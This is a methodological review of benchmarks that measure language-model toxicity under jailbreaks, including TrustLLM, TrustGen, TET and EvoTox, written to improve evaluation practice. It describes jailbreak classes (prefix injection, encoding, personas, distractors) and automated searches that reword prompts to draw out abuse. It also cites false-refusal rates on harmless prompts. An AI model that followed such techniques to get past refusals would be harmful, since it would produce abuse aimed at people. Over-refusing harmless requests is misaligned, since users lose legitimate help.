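Goel and colleagues tested 39 open-weight text models, whose trained parameters are available for download. Every model did worse under attack, and the average share of acceptable responses fell from 79.89% to 60.07%. The hate category had the largest drop of the twelve categories, from 88.90% to 63.19%.

The resilience gap does not measure how toxic the answers are, because a mild violation counts the same as a severe one. The benchmark's jailbreaks are also secret, to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders cannot check whether some of them call for more offensive content than the original prompts did.

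The judge's mistakes make the size of the gap uncertain. When Goel and colleagues checked it on prompts rewritten as jailbreaks, the judge missed 17.1% of violations and wrongly flagged 29.7% of acceptable responses. If *v* is the true share of violations, a judge with these error rates will report

0.829*v* + 0.297(1 − *v*).

With attacks, the judge reported violations in 39.9% of responses. If the error rates from the check applied, the true share was about 19%, close to the 20.1% that the judge reported without attacks.

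The jailbreaks may still have had an effect, because the figure without attacks needs correcting too. The judge's false-alarm rate must have been lower there, since a rate of 29.7% would have produced more than 20.1% reported violations even if every response had been acceptable. Part of the measured gap may therefore come from the judge making more mistakes on jailbroken responses. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's accuracy is too low for a finished benchmark, but they consider its signal stable enough to grade models.

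The gap also depends on which jailbreaks the testers include. The two strongest had a large effect and the weakest had almost none, yet each counts equally towards the score. Adding weak jailbreaks would therefore shrink the gap even if the models stayed the same. MLCommons (2026) has since argued for classifying jailbreaks by how they work, because the classification determines which attacks a benchmark covers and in what proportions.

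## TrustLLM: scoring toxicity on responses to jailbreaks

TrustLLM scores how toxic the answers to its jailbreaks are, whereas AILuminate only counts violations. *Position: TrustLLM* (2024) presented the benchmark, which covers six aspects of trustworthiness, from truthfulness to machine ethics.

TrustLLM argues that models trained with RLHF always refuse to write toxic text, so the usual prompt datasets cannot show how toxic the models could be. When a jailbreak gets past the refusal, the toxicity score of the answer measures what the paper calls the model's "inherent toxicity potential".

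The argument has some merit, because people do use jailbreaks, and two models that refuse equally often can write very different things when a refusal fails. In TrustLLM, GPT-4 refused 85% of the jailbroken requests for toxic text and ChatGLM2 refused 86%. When they complied, GPT-4's answers had an average toxicity of 0.39, compared with 0.14 for ChatGLM2's.

But the score reveals what refusals were hiding only if the model normally refuses the request, the jailbreak removes the refusal without changing the answer, and the answers it obtains resemble the ones the model still withholds. StrongREJECT later tested the second condition.

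These models don't always refuse harmful requests, even without a jailbreak. In a separate TrustLLM test that used plain harmful requests, GPT-4 refused 92%, Vicuna-7b 57% and Baichuan-13b only 11%. With jailbreaks, the three models refused 91%, 60% and 25% of requests. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different requests, and the plain ones mostly concerned harmful acts. Still, Vicuna-7b and Baichuan-13b would probably have answered many of the jailbroken requests without the jailbreak. TrustLLM could have checked this by sending each request both with and without the jailbreak, as AILuminate did.

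### Requests, jailbreaks and models

TrustLLM's jailbreak test contains questions about harmful acts, such as counterfeiting money, and requests for toxic text, such as a malicious remark about someone's relationship. The toxicity score uses only the requests for toxic text, because Perspective API measures rudeness, not danger. Two jailbroken answers that the developers published, about making deepfakes and stealing personal data, scored only 0.112 and 0.094, while two answers to requests for toxic text scored 0.964 and 0.836.

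The developers rewrote the requests with 13 kinds of jailbreak, which they grouped into five classes.

| Class | Kinds | What the jailbreak does |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | 2 | Fixes how the answer must begin, in one case with offensive words |
| Sensitive content removal | 1 | Encodes the request so that its subject is less obvious |
| Style constraint | 6 | Restricts the wording or format of the answer |
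| Persona and scenario | 1 | Places the request in an invented setting |
| Distractor | 3 | Mixes the request with other tasks or steps |

TrustLLM leaves out translated prompts, because their success depends on how well a model handles each language. It also leaves out jailbreaks generated by automated search, some of which require access to the model's internals. The full dataset has more than 46,000 prompts, but the evaluation uses a sample of 50 questions about harmful acts and 50 requests for toxic text for each kind of jailbreak. A model's toxicity score is therefore based on at most 650 responses, 50 for each of the 13 kinds of jailbreak.

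TrustLLM tested 16 models from 2023. Twelve had open weights, including three sizes each of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The other four were ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Baidu's ERNIE. A small classifier labelled each response as a refusal or not, and TrustLLM counted every non-refusal as a successful jailbreak. Perspective API supplied the toxicity scores.

### Which responses the average includes

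TrustLLM's average covers only successful jailbreaks, so it measures conditional toxicity. The paper reports measuring toxicity on the outputs "when LLMs are successfully jailbroken" by requests for toxic content. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* likewise describes the toxicity test as one on "jailbroken cases".

The published figures fit an average that excludes refusals much better than one that includes them. GPT-4 refused 84.8% of the jailbroken requests for toxic text. Its average toxicity was 0.386, and its most toxic answer scored 0.950. If the average included refusals, the compliant answers could have contributed at most 0.152 × 0.950 = 0.144, so the refusals would have had to average at least (0.386 − 0.144) / 0.848 ≈ 0.28, which is very high for a polite refusal. ERNIE refused 97.2% of the requests and had an average toxicity of 0.072, so on the same assumption its refusals could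 have averaged at most 0.074. There is no obvious reason why GPT-4's refusals would be nearly four times as toxic as ERNIE's.

However, people who rerun the benchmark may not get the same measure. According to TrustLLM's *Evaluation* guide, users must run the jailbreak evaluation first and then pass the labelled responses to the toxicity evaluation. That order would let the software use the labels to discard refusals, but the guide does not state that it does, and it does not mention leaving out the questions about harmful acts. Including refusals or those questions would usually lower the average, so a tester should check what the software does before comparing new scores with the published ones.

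### What the scores can support

The table gives results for nine of the 16 models on the requests for toxic text. The number of compliant answers is calculated from the published refusal rates and the 650 prompts.

| Model | Compliance rate | Compliant answers (approx.) | Conditional toxicity | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 15.2% | 99 | 0.386 | 0.950 |
| Vicuna-13b | 18.5% | 120 | 0.374 | 0.964 |
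| ChatGPT | 11.2% | 73 | 0.352 | 0.870 |
| PaLM 2 | 47.7% | 310 | 0.317 | 0.982 |
| Vicuna-33b | 41.8% | 272 | 0.294 | 0.961 |
| Llama2-70b | 4.0% | 26 | 0.248 | 0.787 |
| Vicuna-7b | 40.9% | 266 | 0.213 | 0.956 |
| Baichuan-13b | 69.8% | 454 | 0.112 | 0.950 |
| ERNIE | 2.8% | 18 | 0.072 | 0.215 |

GPT-4, Vicuna-13b and ChatGPT had the highest averages of all 16 models. TrustLLM infers that a significant portion of these models' training data was toxic, but the scores do not support that inference. The same developers trained all three Vicuna models in much the same way, yet the models' averages ranged from 0.213 to 0.374. Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 2 on the same corpus, and their averages ranged from 0.191 to 0.248. Something other than the training data clearly affects the score. One candidate is the ability to follow instructions, which DecodingTrust had already suggested as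 the reason GPT-4 became so toxic under an adversarial system prompt.

A low score can also mean that the model did not understand the request. Most models struggled to decode the encoded prompts, for example, and a confused reply counts as a successful jailbreak if it is not a refusal. This could explain why Baichuan-13b complied often but had low toxicity scores. TrustLLM also tested models on tasks they could not perform, such as telling the time. GPT-4 declined 80.5% of these and Baichuan-13b declined 0.4%. A model that tries to answer almost everything will probably give many irrelevant answers, and those are rarely abusive. If half of the Baichuan-13b replies counted as successful jailbreaks were irrelevant and scored 0.05, the other half would average about 0.17, compared with 0.11 for all of them.

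The order of the top three models is uncertain too. If individual toxicity scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the mean is about 0.03 for GPT-4's 99 answers and 0.035 for ChatGPT's 73. The difference between their means is 0.034, which is smaller than its standard error of about 0.046. ERNIE's low average comes from about 18 answers.

The highest scores are even harder to compare, because a maximum rises with the number of answers, and Baichuan-13b gave about 25 times as many as ERNIE.

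TrustLLM also reports that most of the jailbroken answers, pooled across models, scored below 0.2, and concludes that language models do not generally write highly toxic text. But pooling gives more weight to models that comply more often. Baichuan-13b, PaLM 2, Vicuna-33b and Vicuna-7b supplied more than half of the compliant answers, so the pooled result describes those four models better than it describes GPT-4 or Llama 2.

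### How the choice of average can reverse a ranking

Conditional toxicity, averaged over compliant answers only, and overall toxicity, averaged over all responses, can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose model A complies with 5% of attacks and its compliant answers have an average toxicity of 0.40, while model B complies with 60% and its compliant answers average 0.25. If both models' refusals average 0.05, A has the higher conditional toxicity, but B has the higher overall toxicity, at 0.17 compared with about 0.07 for A.

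| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | 5% | 60% |
| Conditional toxicity | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Overall toxicity | 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0675 | 0.60 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.17 |

A is worse by conditional toxicity and B is worse by overall toxicity, and both calculations are correct. An attacker who sends the same prompts to both models will get much more abuse from B, but when a jailbreak succeeds, A's answer is more abusive on average.

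The earlier formula for overall toxicity can be written as *r* + *c*(*t* − *r*), where *c* is the compliance rate, *t* is conditional toxicity and *r* is the average score of refusals. If two models have the same *r*, the one with the larger *c*(*t* − *r*) has the higher overall toxicity. For model B, this product is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. Model A, whose *t* − *r* is 0.35, would have to comply with about 34% of attacks to match it, since 0.34 × 0.35 ≈ 0.12.

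TrustLLM's own results change order in the same way. If every model's refusals averaged a toxicity of 0.05, GPT-4's overall toxicity on the requests for toxic text would be 0.101 and PaLM 2's would be 0.177. GPT-4 would fall from most toxic to seventh, and PaLM 2 would rise from fourth to most toxic. PaLM 2 would score higher than GPT-4 as long as refusals averaged less than about 0.28.

The order of some other pairs is more sensitive to the average toxicity of refusals. If that average is 0.05, Baichuan-13b has a slightly higher overall toxicity than ChatGPT (0.093 against 0.084), even though its compliant answers were less than a third as toxic. If the average were 0.07, ChatGPT would have the higher overall toxicity. Testers who publish an overall score should therefore also publish the average for refusals.

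TrustLLM also tested for false refusals with 200 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about how to crush an empty can. Llama2-13b refused 55% of them and GPT-4 refused 8.5%. Models that refused more of these prompts also tended to resist jailbreaks better, so some of the difference in compliance rates may reflect general caution rather than a better grasp of which requests are harmful.

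### TrustGen's low scores

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, introduced TrustGen, a successor to TrustLLM that generates new test prompts so that the evaluation does not go out of date. They say they measured toxicity as TrustLLM did, but they describe the result as the average toxicity score of the models' responses in the jailbreak evaluation and don't mention excluding refusals, so it is unclear whether the average includes them.

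For each of 45 unsafe topics, a web-browsing program finds examples and a language model turns them into harmful requests. The platform then applies jailbreaks to the requests. Huang and colleagues list 15 kinds. For ten of them, a language model rewrites the request using a description of what the jailbreak should achieve. Ordinary software handles the other five, for example by adding typing errors. Another language model paraphrases the requests to make them more varied. The researchers judged the responses with Llama Guard 3, a Meta model trained to distinguish safe from unsafe text.

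OpenAI's o1 and the Claude and Gemini models refused more than 90% of the jailbroken requests, while Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, refused only about 60%. Yet toxicity was low for most models, apart from some extreme answers, and Huang and colleagues found no substantial difference between open and proprietary models. They infer that open-source developers can control toxicity as well as proprietary developers, and that the techniques for doing so are widely available.

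If the averages include refusals, the similar scores are weak evidence for that conclusion, because two models can have the same average toxicity even if they differ greatly in how often they comply and how toxic their responses are when they do.

TrustGen's topics would keep the scores low even if the researchers did exclude refusals. The 45 topics cover many kinds of unsafe request, and TrustLLM had found that answers to questions about harmful acts scored about 0.1 despite their content. Calm instructions for committing fraud are harmful but not rude. If such answers make up most of the successful jailbreaks, Perspective API will give similar low scores to models that respond very differently to requests for abusive text.

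TrustGen's results also may not describe the models alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that proprietary services may refuse more often because separate filters check inputs and outputs. When a filter blocks an answer, the tester never sees what the model wrote. A test of the deployed service should include the filter, but the score is then little evidence of how toxic the model would be without it.

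TrustGen's low scores do not show that models have become less toxic since TrustLLM, because the requests, the jailbreaks and the judge all changed between the two benchmarks. A comparison over time would need both generations of models to answer the same prompts, with the same rule for refusals.

### Each model's score comes from different prompts

Excluding refusals means that each model's conditional toxicity is based only on the prompts that model failed to refuse, so two models' scores can come from almost entirely different requests.

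The effect is easiest to see by treating refused prompts as missing data. Model A answered 5% of the prompts with an average toxicity of 0.40. Those answers contribute 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02 to its latent toxicity on the whole set. The missing answers to the other 95% could average anything from 0 to 1, so its latent toxicity could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.97. In general,

*ct* ≤ latent toxicity ≤ *ct* + (1 − *c*).

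The width of this range equals the refusal rate. Model B refuses 40% of the time, and its range is 0.15 to 0.55. That lies entirely inside model A's range, so we cannot tell from the data which model has the higher latent toxicity.

TrustLLM's results are consistent with similarly wide ranges of latent toxicity. On the jailbroken requests, latent toxicity could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.08 to 0.38 for Baichuan-13b, and 0.002 to 0.974 for ERNIE. TrustLLM's method works least well on the models that refuse most, even though it was meant for those models.

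These ranges hold whatever the missing answers would have scored, so they include extreme values, most of which are implausible. For example, a tester could reasonably doubt that GPT-4's withheld answers would average above 0.9. But narrowing the ranges requires some reason to think that the missing answers resemble the observed ones, and there are reasons to suspect they would be more toxic as well as reasons to suspect they would be less toxic.

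As in the earlier example, conditional toxicity is too low if a model refuses the most offensive requests. It is too high if the model complies mainly with the jailbreaks that produce the most offensive text. Suppose that half of a benchmark's prompts use a jailbreak that only sets a scene, and the other half use one that demands swearing. Models C and D write equally toxic answers. Both average 0.20 when the prompt sets a scene and 0.80 when it demands swearing. Model D complies with 60% of each kind, so its conditional toxicity is 0.50. Model C complies with 2% of the scene-setting prompts and 8% of the swearing ones. Its conditional toxicity is

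(0.02 × 0.20 + 0.08 × 0.80) / (0.02 + 0.08) = 0.68.

Model C looks considerably more toxic, but the only difference between the models is which prompts they refuse.

In TrustLLM, the success rate varied between the 13 kinds of jailbreak, and one kind required the model to begin with offensive words. The printed answer that scored 0.836 starts with a burst of swearing, followed by a fairly mild remark telling an unwanted admirer to go away. A model that failed mainly on that kind of jailbreak could easily get a high average toxicity score, however restrained its other answers were.

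### Steering a model towards joy or anger

Selection may also partly explain the earlier result that the "joyful" models in *Psychological Steering in LLMs* were easier to jailbreak than neutral ones but less toxic when jailbroken. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They steered it mainly by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations as it generated text. They derived each pattern from text that expressed the corresponding emotion.

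The angry models did worse than the neutral one on both the jailbreak and toxicity tests. The joyful model was easier to jailbreak whether the steering used a prompt or a change to the activations. Steering the model towards conscientiousness, a personality trait, reduced its toxicity.

The joyful model's lower toxicity does not show that joy made it write more mildly, because it also answered more prompts. Suppose the neutral model answers ten prompts with an average toxicity of 0.40. The joyful model gives the same answers to those ten, and also answers 20 milder requests that the neutral model refused, with an average of 0.15. Its conditional toxicity is (10 × 0.40 + 20 × 0.15) / 30 ≈ 0.23, which is more than 40% lower than the neutral model's, even though their answers to the ten shared prompts are identical.

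The study directly compares the models on only one prompt, a jailbroken request for help with creating a false identity. The angry model's response scored 0.91, the joyful model's 0.39 and the neutral model's 0.41. Anger clearly made this response more toxic, but the 0.02 difference between joy and neutrality is too small to mean anything in one example.

The same example exposes a weakness in how testers divide responses. The angry model declined to help and then insulted the user at length. If a classifier labels this as a refusal, the most toxic of the three responses drops out of the conditional average. If it labels the response as compliance, the response counts as an answer to a request that the model never fulfilled. The usual assumption that refusals are polite does not hold for a model in this state. The researchers also warn that the automatic evaluators in some other TrustLLM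 tests often misjudge strongly emotional answers, and the classifier that detects refusals may have the same problem.

### Making fairer comparisons

The simplest remedy is to report both the compliance rate and conditional toxicity. If the average toxicity score of refusals is also reported, readers can calculate overall toxicity and the possible range of latent toxicity. TrustLLM reports the refusal rate for requests for toxic text and the average toxicity, so readers can work out the ranges above. It does not report an average for refusals.

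The toxicity score and the refusal rate should cover the same requests. GPT-4 refused 98.0% of the jailbroken questions about harmful acts but only 84.8% of the requests for toxic text. Combining its toxicity score with its 91.4% refusal rate for the whole jailbreak test would underestimate how often it wrote abuse.

Reporting both rates does not make the conditional scores comparable, because they still come from different prompts. To compare two models' writing, a tester can use only the prompts that both models answered. If *S* is the set of shared prompts, *n* is their number, and *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the two models' toxicity scores on prompt *i*, the comparison is

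average difference = (1/*n*) × the sum of (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) over all prompts in *S*.

This removes any difference caused by one model answering harsher requests than the other. It gives the correct difference of zero for the joyful and neutral models in the invented example.

The drawback is that the two models may have few answered prompts in common. Of 650 prompts, model A answers about 33 and model B answers 390. If they comply independently, both answer only about 20. If the score differences on those prompts have a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error is roughly ±0.13, almost as large as the 0.15 gap between the models' conditional scores. ERNIE and Llama2-70b answered about 18 and 26 of TrustLLM's requests for toxic text. If their failures to refuse were unrelated, they would probably have at most one answered prompt in common.

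The shared prompts are also unusual, since they are the ones that worked on the stricter model. The comparison is valid for those prompts but may not hold for others. It is also hard to rank many models this way, because different pairs of models share different sets of prompts, and there may be no prompt that all 16 models answered.

Sampling each prompt several times can recover more answers, but the tester has to average them within each prompt before averaging across prompts. Suppose a model answers one prompt in nine of ten attempts, with a toxicity of 0.20, and another in one of ten, with a toxicity of 0.80. Pooling the ten answers gives an average of 0.26, because nine of them come from the first prompt. Averaging within each prompt first gives 0.50, which is the model's latent toxicity on that pair if the refused attempts would have produced similar answers. Prompts that the model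 refuses every time are still missing from the average.

A tester can similarly correct for the mix of jailbreaks by calculating conditional toxicity separately for each kind and weighting the kinds equally. Models C and D would then both score 0.50, as they should. TrustLLM already lets users obtain separate refusal rates for each kind of jailbreak, so they could report toxicity the same way. The problem is again too few answers. GPT-4's 99 compliant answers average fewer than eight per kind across the 13 kinds, and a model such as ERNIE would have none for some kinds.

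More effective attacks would leave less missing data. If a jailbreak worked on 95% of a set of prompts, the range for latent toxicity on that set would be only 0.05 wide. But the range would still describe the toxicity of answers under that jailbreak, and a jailbreak strong enough to overcome nearly every refusal may also change what the model writes.

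## TET and EvoTox: finding toxic answers with realistic prompts

Instead of writing their own jailbreaks, testers can use prompts that people have sent to chat models or plausibly might send. TET (Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity) is a set of prompts from real conversations. EvoTox is a program that starts from a plain question and repeatedly rewords it to make the answers more toxic. Each drew far more toxic text from chat models than the prompt sets its developers compared it with. However, both methods choose prompts by how toxic the answers are, which limits what their scores can show.

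### How TET selects its prompts

Luong, Le and colleagues (2024) object in *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models* that the prompts in the usual datasets do not resemble what people type to chat models. RealToxicityPrompts consists of half sentences, and testers using ToxiGen often show a model seven statements about a minority group and ask it to respond in a similar style.

Luong and colleagues started instead from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of over one million conversations with 25 language models. The conversations came from about 210,000 internet addresses. The researchers looked only at the first prompt and first response in each conversation, and narrowed the collection in two steps:

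1. They scored the responses with HateBERT, a classifier trained on messages from controversial Reddit communities, and kept the prompts whose responses scored above 0.5. This left 6,571 prompts.
2. They had five open-weight models answer all 6,571 prompts and scored the answers with Perspective API on six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. For each attribute, they ranked the prompts by each model's score, averaged the five rankings and took the top 1,000. The six lists overlapped, leaving 2,546 different prompts.

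The first step gives a rough idea of how often the 25 models wrote hateful text in actual use. If the researchers did not merge duplicate prompts, HateBERT flagged the first response in less than 0.7% of conversations. The final 2,546 prompts are realistic in that people sent them, but they are far from typical, since they come from about 0.25% of the collection.

Luong and colleagues tested eleven models on TET and multiplied the Perspective scores by 100. Llama2-70B-Chat had the lowest average toxicity, at 17.9, and OpenChat 3.5 had the highest, at 58.5. Gemini Pro scored 27.6.

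They also compared TET with ToxiGen-S, a sample of ToxiGen prompts matched to TET by toxicity. They took each prompt's highest score on the six attributes and sampled ToxiGen to get a distribution of these scores similar to TET's.

| Model | Toxicity, TET | Toxicity, ToxiGen-S | Identity attack, TET | Identity attack, ToxiGen-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 24.4 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 23.0 | 11.8 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
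| Orca2-7B | 41.8 | 8.3 | 27.8 | 5.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | 53.9 | 18.5 | 32.7 | 17.3 |

All four models scored higher on TET than on ToxiGen-S for every attribute, except that Llama2-7B-Chat scored slightly higher on ToxiGen-S for identity attacks. Luong and colleagues attribute this exception to ToxiGen's prompts, which are all about minority groups, so the responses usually are too.

The 11.8 for Llama2-7B-Chat can be consistent with Meta's near-zero result for the largest Llama 2 chat model on ToxiGen. Meta reported the share of outputs that a classifier labelled toxic, while the 11.8 is an average score of 0.118, which can come entirely from responses that score well below 0.5.

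### Choosing prompts by their outcomes

TET's advantage over ToxiGen-S comes largely from how Luong and colleagues selected the prompts. They kept the TET prompts because they had drawn toxic answers, but chose the ToxiGen-S prompts without looking at the answers. If they had also kept only the ToxiGen prompts with the most toxic answers, ToxiGen would have scored higher too. Matching the prompts by toxicity score does not correct for this, because it does not take the answers into account. It also does not match the kind of toxicity, so a prompt that scores 0.6 for profanity can be paired with one that scores 0.6 for identity attack.

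A tester who selects prompts by their outcomes can also mistake luck for a property of the prompt. Suppose each of 100,000 prompts has a 1% chance of drawing a toxic answer on each attempt. A tester who keeps the prompts whose first answer was toxic will have about 1,000. On a second attempt, only about ten of those will draw a toxic answer.

TET is less prone to this problem because its prompts had to draw toxic answers from several models. ChatGPT was not used in the second step and still averaged 24.4, so the prompts' effect carries over to other models.

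The selection could still distort the ranking of models. Luong and colleagues chose the prompts partly by using five models (Llama2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B, OpenChat 3.5, Orca2-7B and Zephyr-7B), then tested the same five on those prompts. For example, two models could each score 0.8 on a tenth of all prompts and 0.1 on the rest, with no relation between the prompts on which each scores high. If a tester keeps only the prompts on which the first model scores 0.8, the second will average 0.17 on them, although the two are equally toxic overall.

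Averaging the rankings of five models weakens this effect, and the results show only mixed signs of it. Llama2-7B-Chat scored higher than the two larger Llama2 chat models, which were not used to choose the prompts (23.0 against 18.3 and 17.9). Mistral-7B likewise scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B (54.4 against 44.4), but Orca2-7B scored slightly lower than Orca2-13B. Model size could explain any of these differences. Llama2-7B-Chat also scored lower than Gemini Pro despite being used to choose the prompts, so the selection cannot account for the whole ranking. Choosing the prompts with one group of models and ranking another would be a cleaner design.

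TET's averages appear to measure overall toxicity rather than conditional toxicity for jailbreaks, because Luong and colleagues describe no step that removes refusals. The averages also combine jailbreaks with plain requests, and the researchers say that it is hard to classify every prompt as one or the other.

Of the 2,546 prompts, 630 looked harmless, scoring no higher than 0.3 on any Perspective attribute. Yet 129 of Llama2-7B-Chat's responses to them exceeded 0.3 on at least one attribute. A filter that applied this threshold only to prompts would have let all 630 through. Because of how these prompts were selected, the rate of about 20% does not apply to harmless-looking prompts in general.

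### One template can reverse a ranking

Luong and colleagues picked out five jailbreak templates that each appear in more than 20 TET prompts, and reported the average toxicity of four models on each template.

| Template | ChatGPT 3.5 | Orca2-7B | OpenChat 3.5 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9 | 40.9 | 24.9 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 58.3 | 25.8 | 56.8 | 69.8 |
| 3 | 31.4 | 60.6 | 60.4 | 57.9 |
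| 4 | 5.7 | 49.2 | 41.6 | 55.6 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 44.5 | 67.5 | 61.8 |

Orca2-7B is much more toxic than ChatGPT on TET as a whole and on four of the templates. But on template 2, ChatGPT scored 58.3 and Orca2-7B scored 25.8, so a tester who used only that template would conclude that ChatGPT was more than twice as toxic. The ranking of the three open-weight models also changes between templates, and each is the most toxic of the four models on at least one.

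Template 2 asks the model to rewrite the titles of pornographic videos. ChatGPT's answers averaged 57.9 for profanity but 17.6 for insults, so the high profanity score mostly reflects the sexual vocabulary the task calls for. Orca2-7B may have chosen milder words, refused more often or done the task badly.

Differences in how often ChatGPT complied could explain the whole range of its scores. If its refusals averaged 0.03 and its compliant answers averaged 0.60 on every template, a compliance rate of 97% would produce the score of 0.583 on template 2, and a rate of 0.4% would produce the 0.032 on template 5. Without refusal rates for each template, readers cannot tell whether the compliant answers differed in toxicity from one template to another.

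Using several templates reduces, but does not remove, the results' dependence on any one of them. With all five templates weighted equally, ChatGPT averages 23.5 and Orca2-7B averages 44.2, nearly twice as much. Without template 2, the averages are 14.8 and 48.8, and Orca2-7B appears more than three times as toxic. A test that uses templates should therefore report a score for each one, so that readers can see whether the models rank in the same order on all of them.

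A defence's effect also depends on the template. A protective system prompt written by Meta cut OpenChat's average toxicity from 0.54 to 0.27. On template 4, the same kind of system prompt raised Orca2-13B's average from 0.55 to 0.62.

### EvoTox: searching for more toxic answers

A fixed set of prompts can only test weaknesses that someone has already found. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025) presents EvoTox, which searches for new prompts that suit the model under test. It starts with a question from HarmfulQA, a set of about 1,900 questions that might draw harmful answers. A second language model rewords the question in five ways, the model under test answers each version, and Perspective API scores the answers for toxicity. EvoTox keeps the version with the most toxic answer, unless the original question's answer scored higher, and repeats the process. A standard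 session has ten rounds, or 50 tests.

The score is the highest of six Perspective attribute scores, including one for sexually explicit content, so it cannot be compared with the toxicity scores from TET or TrustLLM.

Corbo and colleagues tested four models: Mistral (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion), Vicuna (13 billion) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). They used a fifth model, an uncensored version of Vicuna (also 13 billion), only to reword questions.

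They compared EvoTox with five other methods:

- HarmfulQA questions drawn at random and left unchanged
- AdvBench, a set of about 1,000 harmful requests
- MaliciousInstruct, a set of 100 malicious instructions
- 80 published jailbreak templates
- AutoDAN, a program that generates jailbreaks automatically.

AutoDAN needs the model's token probabilities, so the researchers left it out for DeepSeek-V3, which they reached only through its public service. They allowed every method the same number of tests and repeated each session 100 times.

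EvoTox found answers that were significantly more toxic than those found by every other method on every model, with effect sizes above 0.9. The effect size is the probability that a randomly chosen EvoTox session has a higher best score than a randomly chosen session of the other method, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means no difference. The largest values were 1.0 against random questions and 0.99 against jailbreaks. Jailbreak templates occasionally scored higher than EvoTox, but their average score was much lower.

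An effect size of 1.0 means that every score in one set is higher than every score in the other, but it does not measure how much higher. In preliminary runs, EvoTox's average score levelled off at about 0.35. EvoTox therefore outscored random questions very consistently, even though Perspective API would not rate its typical best answer as probably toxic.

The comparison also favours EvoTox because EvoTox changes what the prompts ask for. Each rewording is meant to elicit racist, sexist, homophobic, insulting or generally toxic content, so a question about hacking can become one that invites abusive language. The harmful requests in the other sets often call for calm instructions. AutoDAN had the lowest refusal rate of all the methods, but its answers were much less toxic, probably because it searches for prompts that the model will comply with, regardless of how rude the answers are.

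A useful baseline would be 50 rewordings towards toxic content with no selection between rounds. If these scored nearly as high as EvoTox's prompts, most of the gain would come from asking for abuse, and the search would add little. A baseline of random HarmfulQA questions cannot separate the effect of asking for abuse from the effect of the search. As with DecodingTrust's adversarial system prompt, a high score may also reflect the model's obedience more than hidden toxicity.

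EvoTox is fairly quick to run. It spends most of its time waiting for the tested model's answers, which took about ten seconds each. Rewording the questions increased the average running time by 22% for Mistral, 27% for Llama 3 and 35% for Vicuna. Corbo and colleagues did not measure this increase for DeepSeek-V3 because they had no control over the servers.

### Human ratings of the prompts and answers

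To test whether EvoTox's prompts are more realistic than jailbreaks, Corbo and colleagues asked 81 people to compare pairs of prompts for fluency, on a scale from −1 to 1 where positive numbers favour EvoTox. EvoTox averaged 0.50 against jailbreak templates and 0.13 against AutoDAN, but −0.14 against the original HarmfulQA questions. The raters agreed only slightly in these comparisons.

The raters judged how easily they could read the prompts, not whether anyone would send them, so their ratings cover only part of realism. TET has better evidence that its prompts are realistic because people did send them, while EvoTox's prompts can be grammatical and still be very unlikely in use.

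Thirty psychologists and psychotherapists then rated the toxicity of answers from 1 (not toxic) to 5 (extremely toxic). Answers to the original questions averaged 1.6, and answers to the reworded ones averaged 4.5. Agreement among the raters was moderate. All the raters were Western European, and Corbo and colleagues do not generalise the result to other cultures.

The experts' ratings confirm that the search found text that people consider abusive, which a classifier score alone could not establish. The experts did not rate any answers to jailbreaks, so their ratings do not confirm the advantage over jailbreaks. Their average of 4.5 is harsher than a typical classifier score of 0.35 would suggest, perhaps because the sample included 30 reworded prompts or because the classifier made errors.

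### Why the best score depends on the search

The most toxic answer found by a search depends on how many tests the search runs. Suppose one in 1,000 rewordings produces an extremely toxic answer. If a search tried rewordings of prompts to the same model at random, it would find such an answer in about 5% of sessions with 50 tests and 99% of sessions with 5,000. A search that learns from earlier answers would usually need fewer tests, but its result would still depend on how many it ran.

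Later systems have the same property. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) searches for several families of toxic prompts at once and defines each family's quality as the highest score of any member. The paper notes that this value rises when the search finds a higher-scoring member and never falls.

Corbo and colleagues chose ten rounds because further rounds improved the average score by less than 0.01. The limit on rounds is therefore less of a concern for EvoTox, but a plateau may reflect the limits of the search as well as those of the tested model. Scores rose faster and peaked higher when the uncensored version of Vicuna reworded the questions than when models reworded questions for themselves, so a plateau with one rewording model is not an upper limit on how toxic the tested model can become.

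Chance raises the best score, as it does expected maximum toxicity. Chance does not explain EvoTox's lead, because the methods it was compared with had the same number of tests. Because of chance, though, the best score is a poor measure of how the winning prompt usually behaves.

*ToxSearch* (2025), a related system that aims to measure worst-case risk, also scores each prompt on one response and does not sample more. A tester could correct for luck by sampling many new responses to the highest-scoring prompt, then reporting their average score and how often the model refuses.

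Some searches account for refusals, but only to steer the search. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies the score of a refusal by 0.85. A polite refusal scoring 0.05 would drop to 0.0425, and an abusive refusal scoring 0.80 would drop to 0.68, which could still be higher than the scores of most compliant answers. The penalty does not produce separate figures for compliance and conditional toxicity.

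Even a perfect search would not measure how often a model is toxic in use, because that depends on how often people send the prompts the search finds. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn that optimised prompts can reveal behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice. A search can also miss common failures if it explores the wrong kinds of prompts or gets stuck before it finds the worst ones.

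### Estimating the probability of rare answers

Jones and colleagues propose measuring each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled answer shows a given behaviour. Small probabilities accumulate over many queries, as they do over repeated answers to one prompt. If 10,000 queries each have a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the behaviour, there is a 63% chance that it appears at least once, even though no single query looks dangerous.

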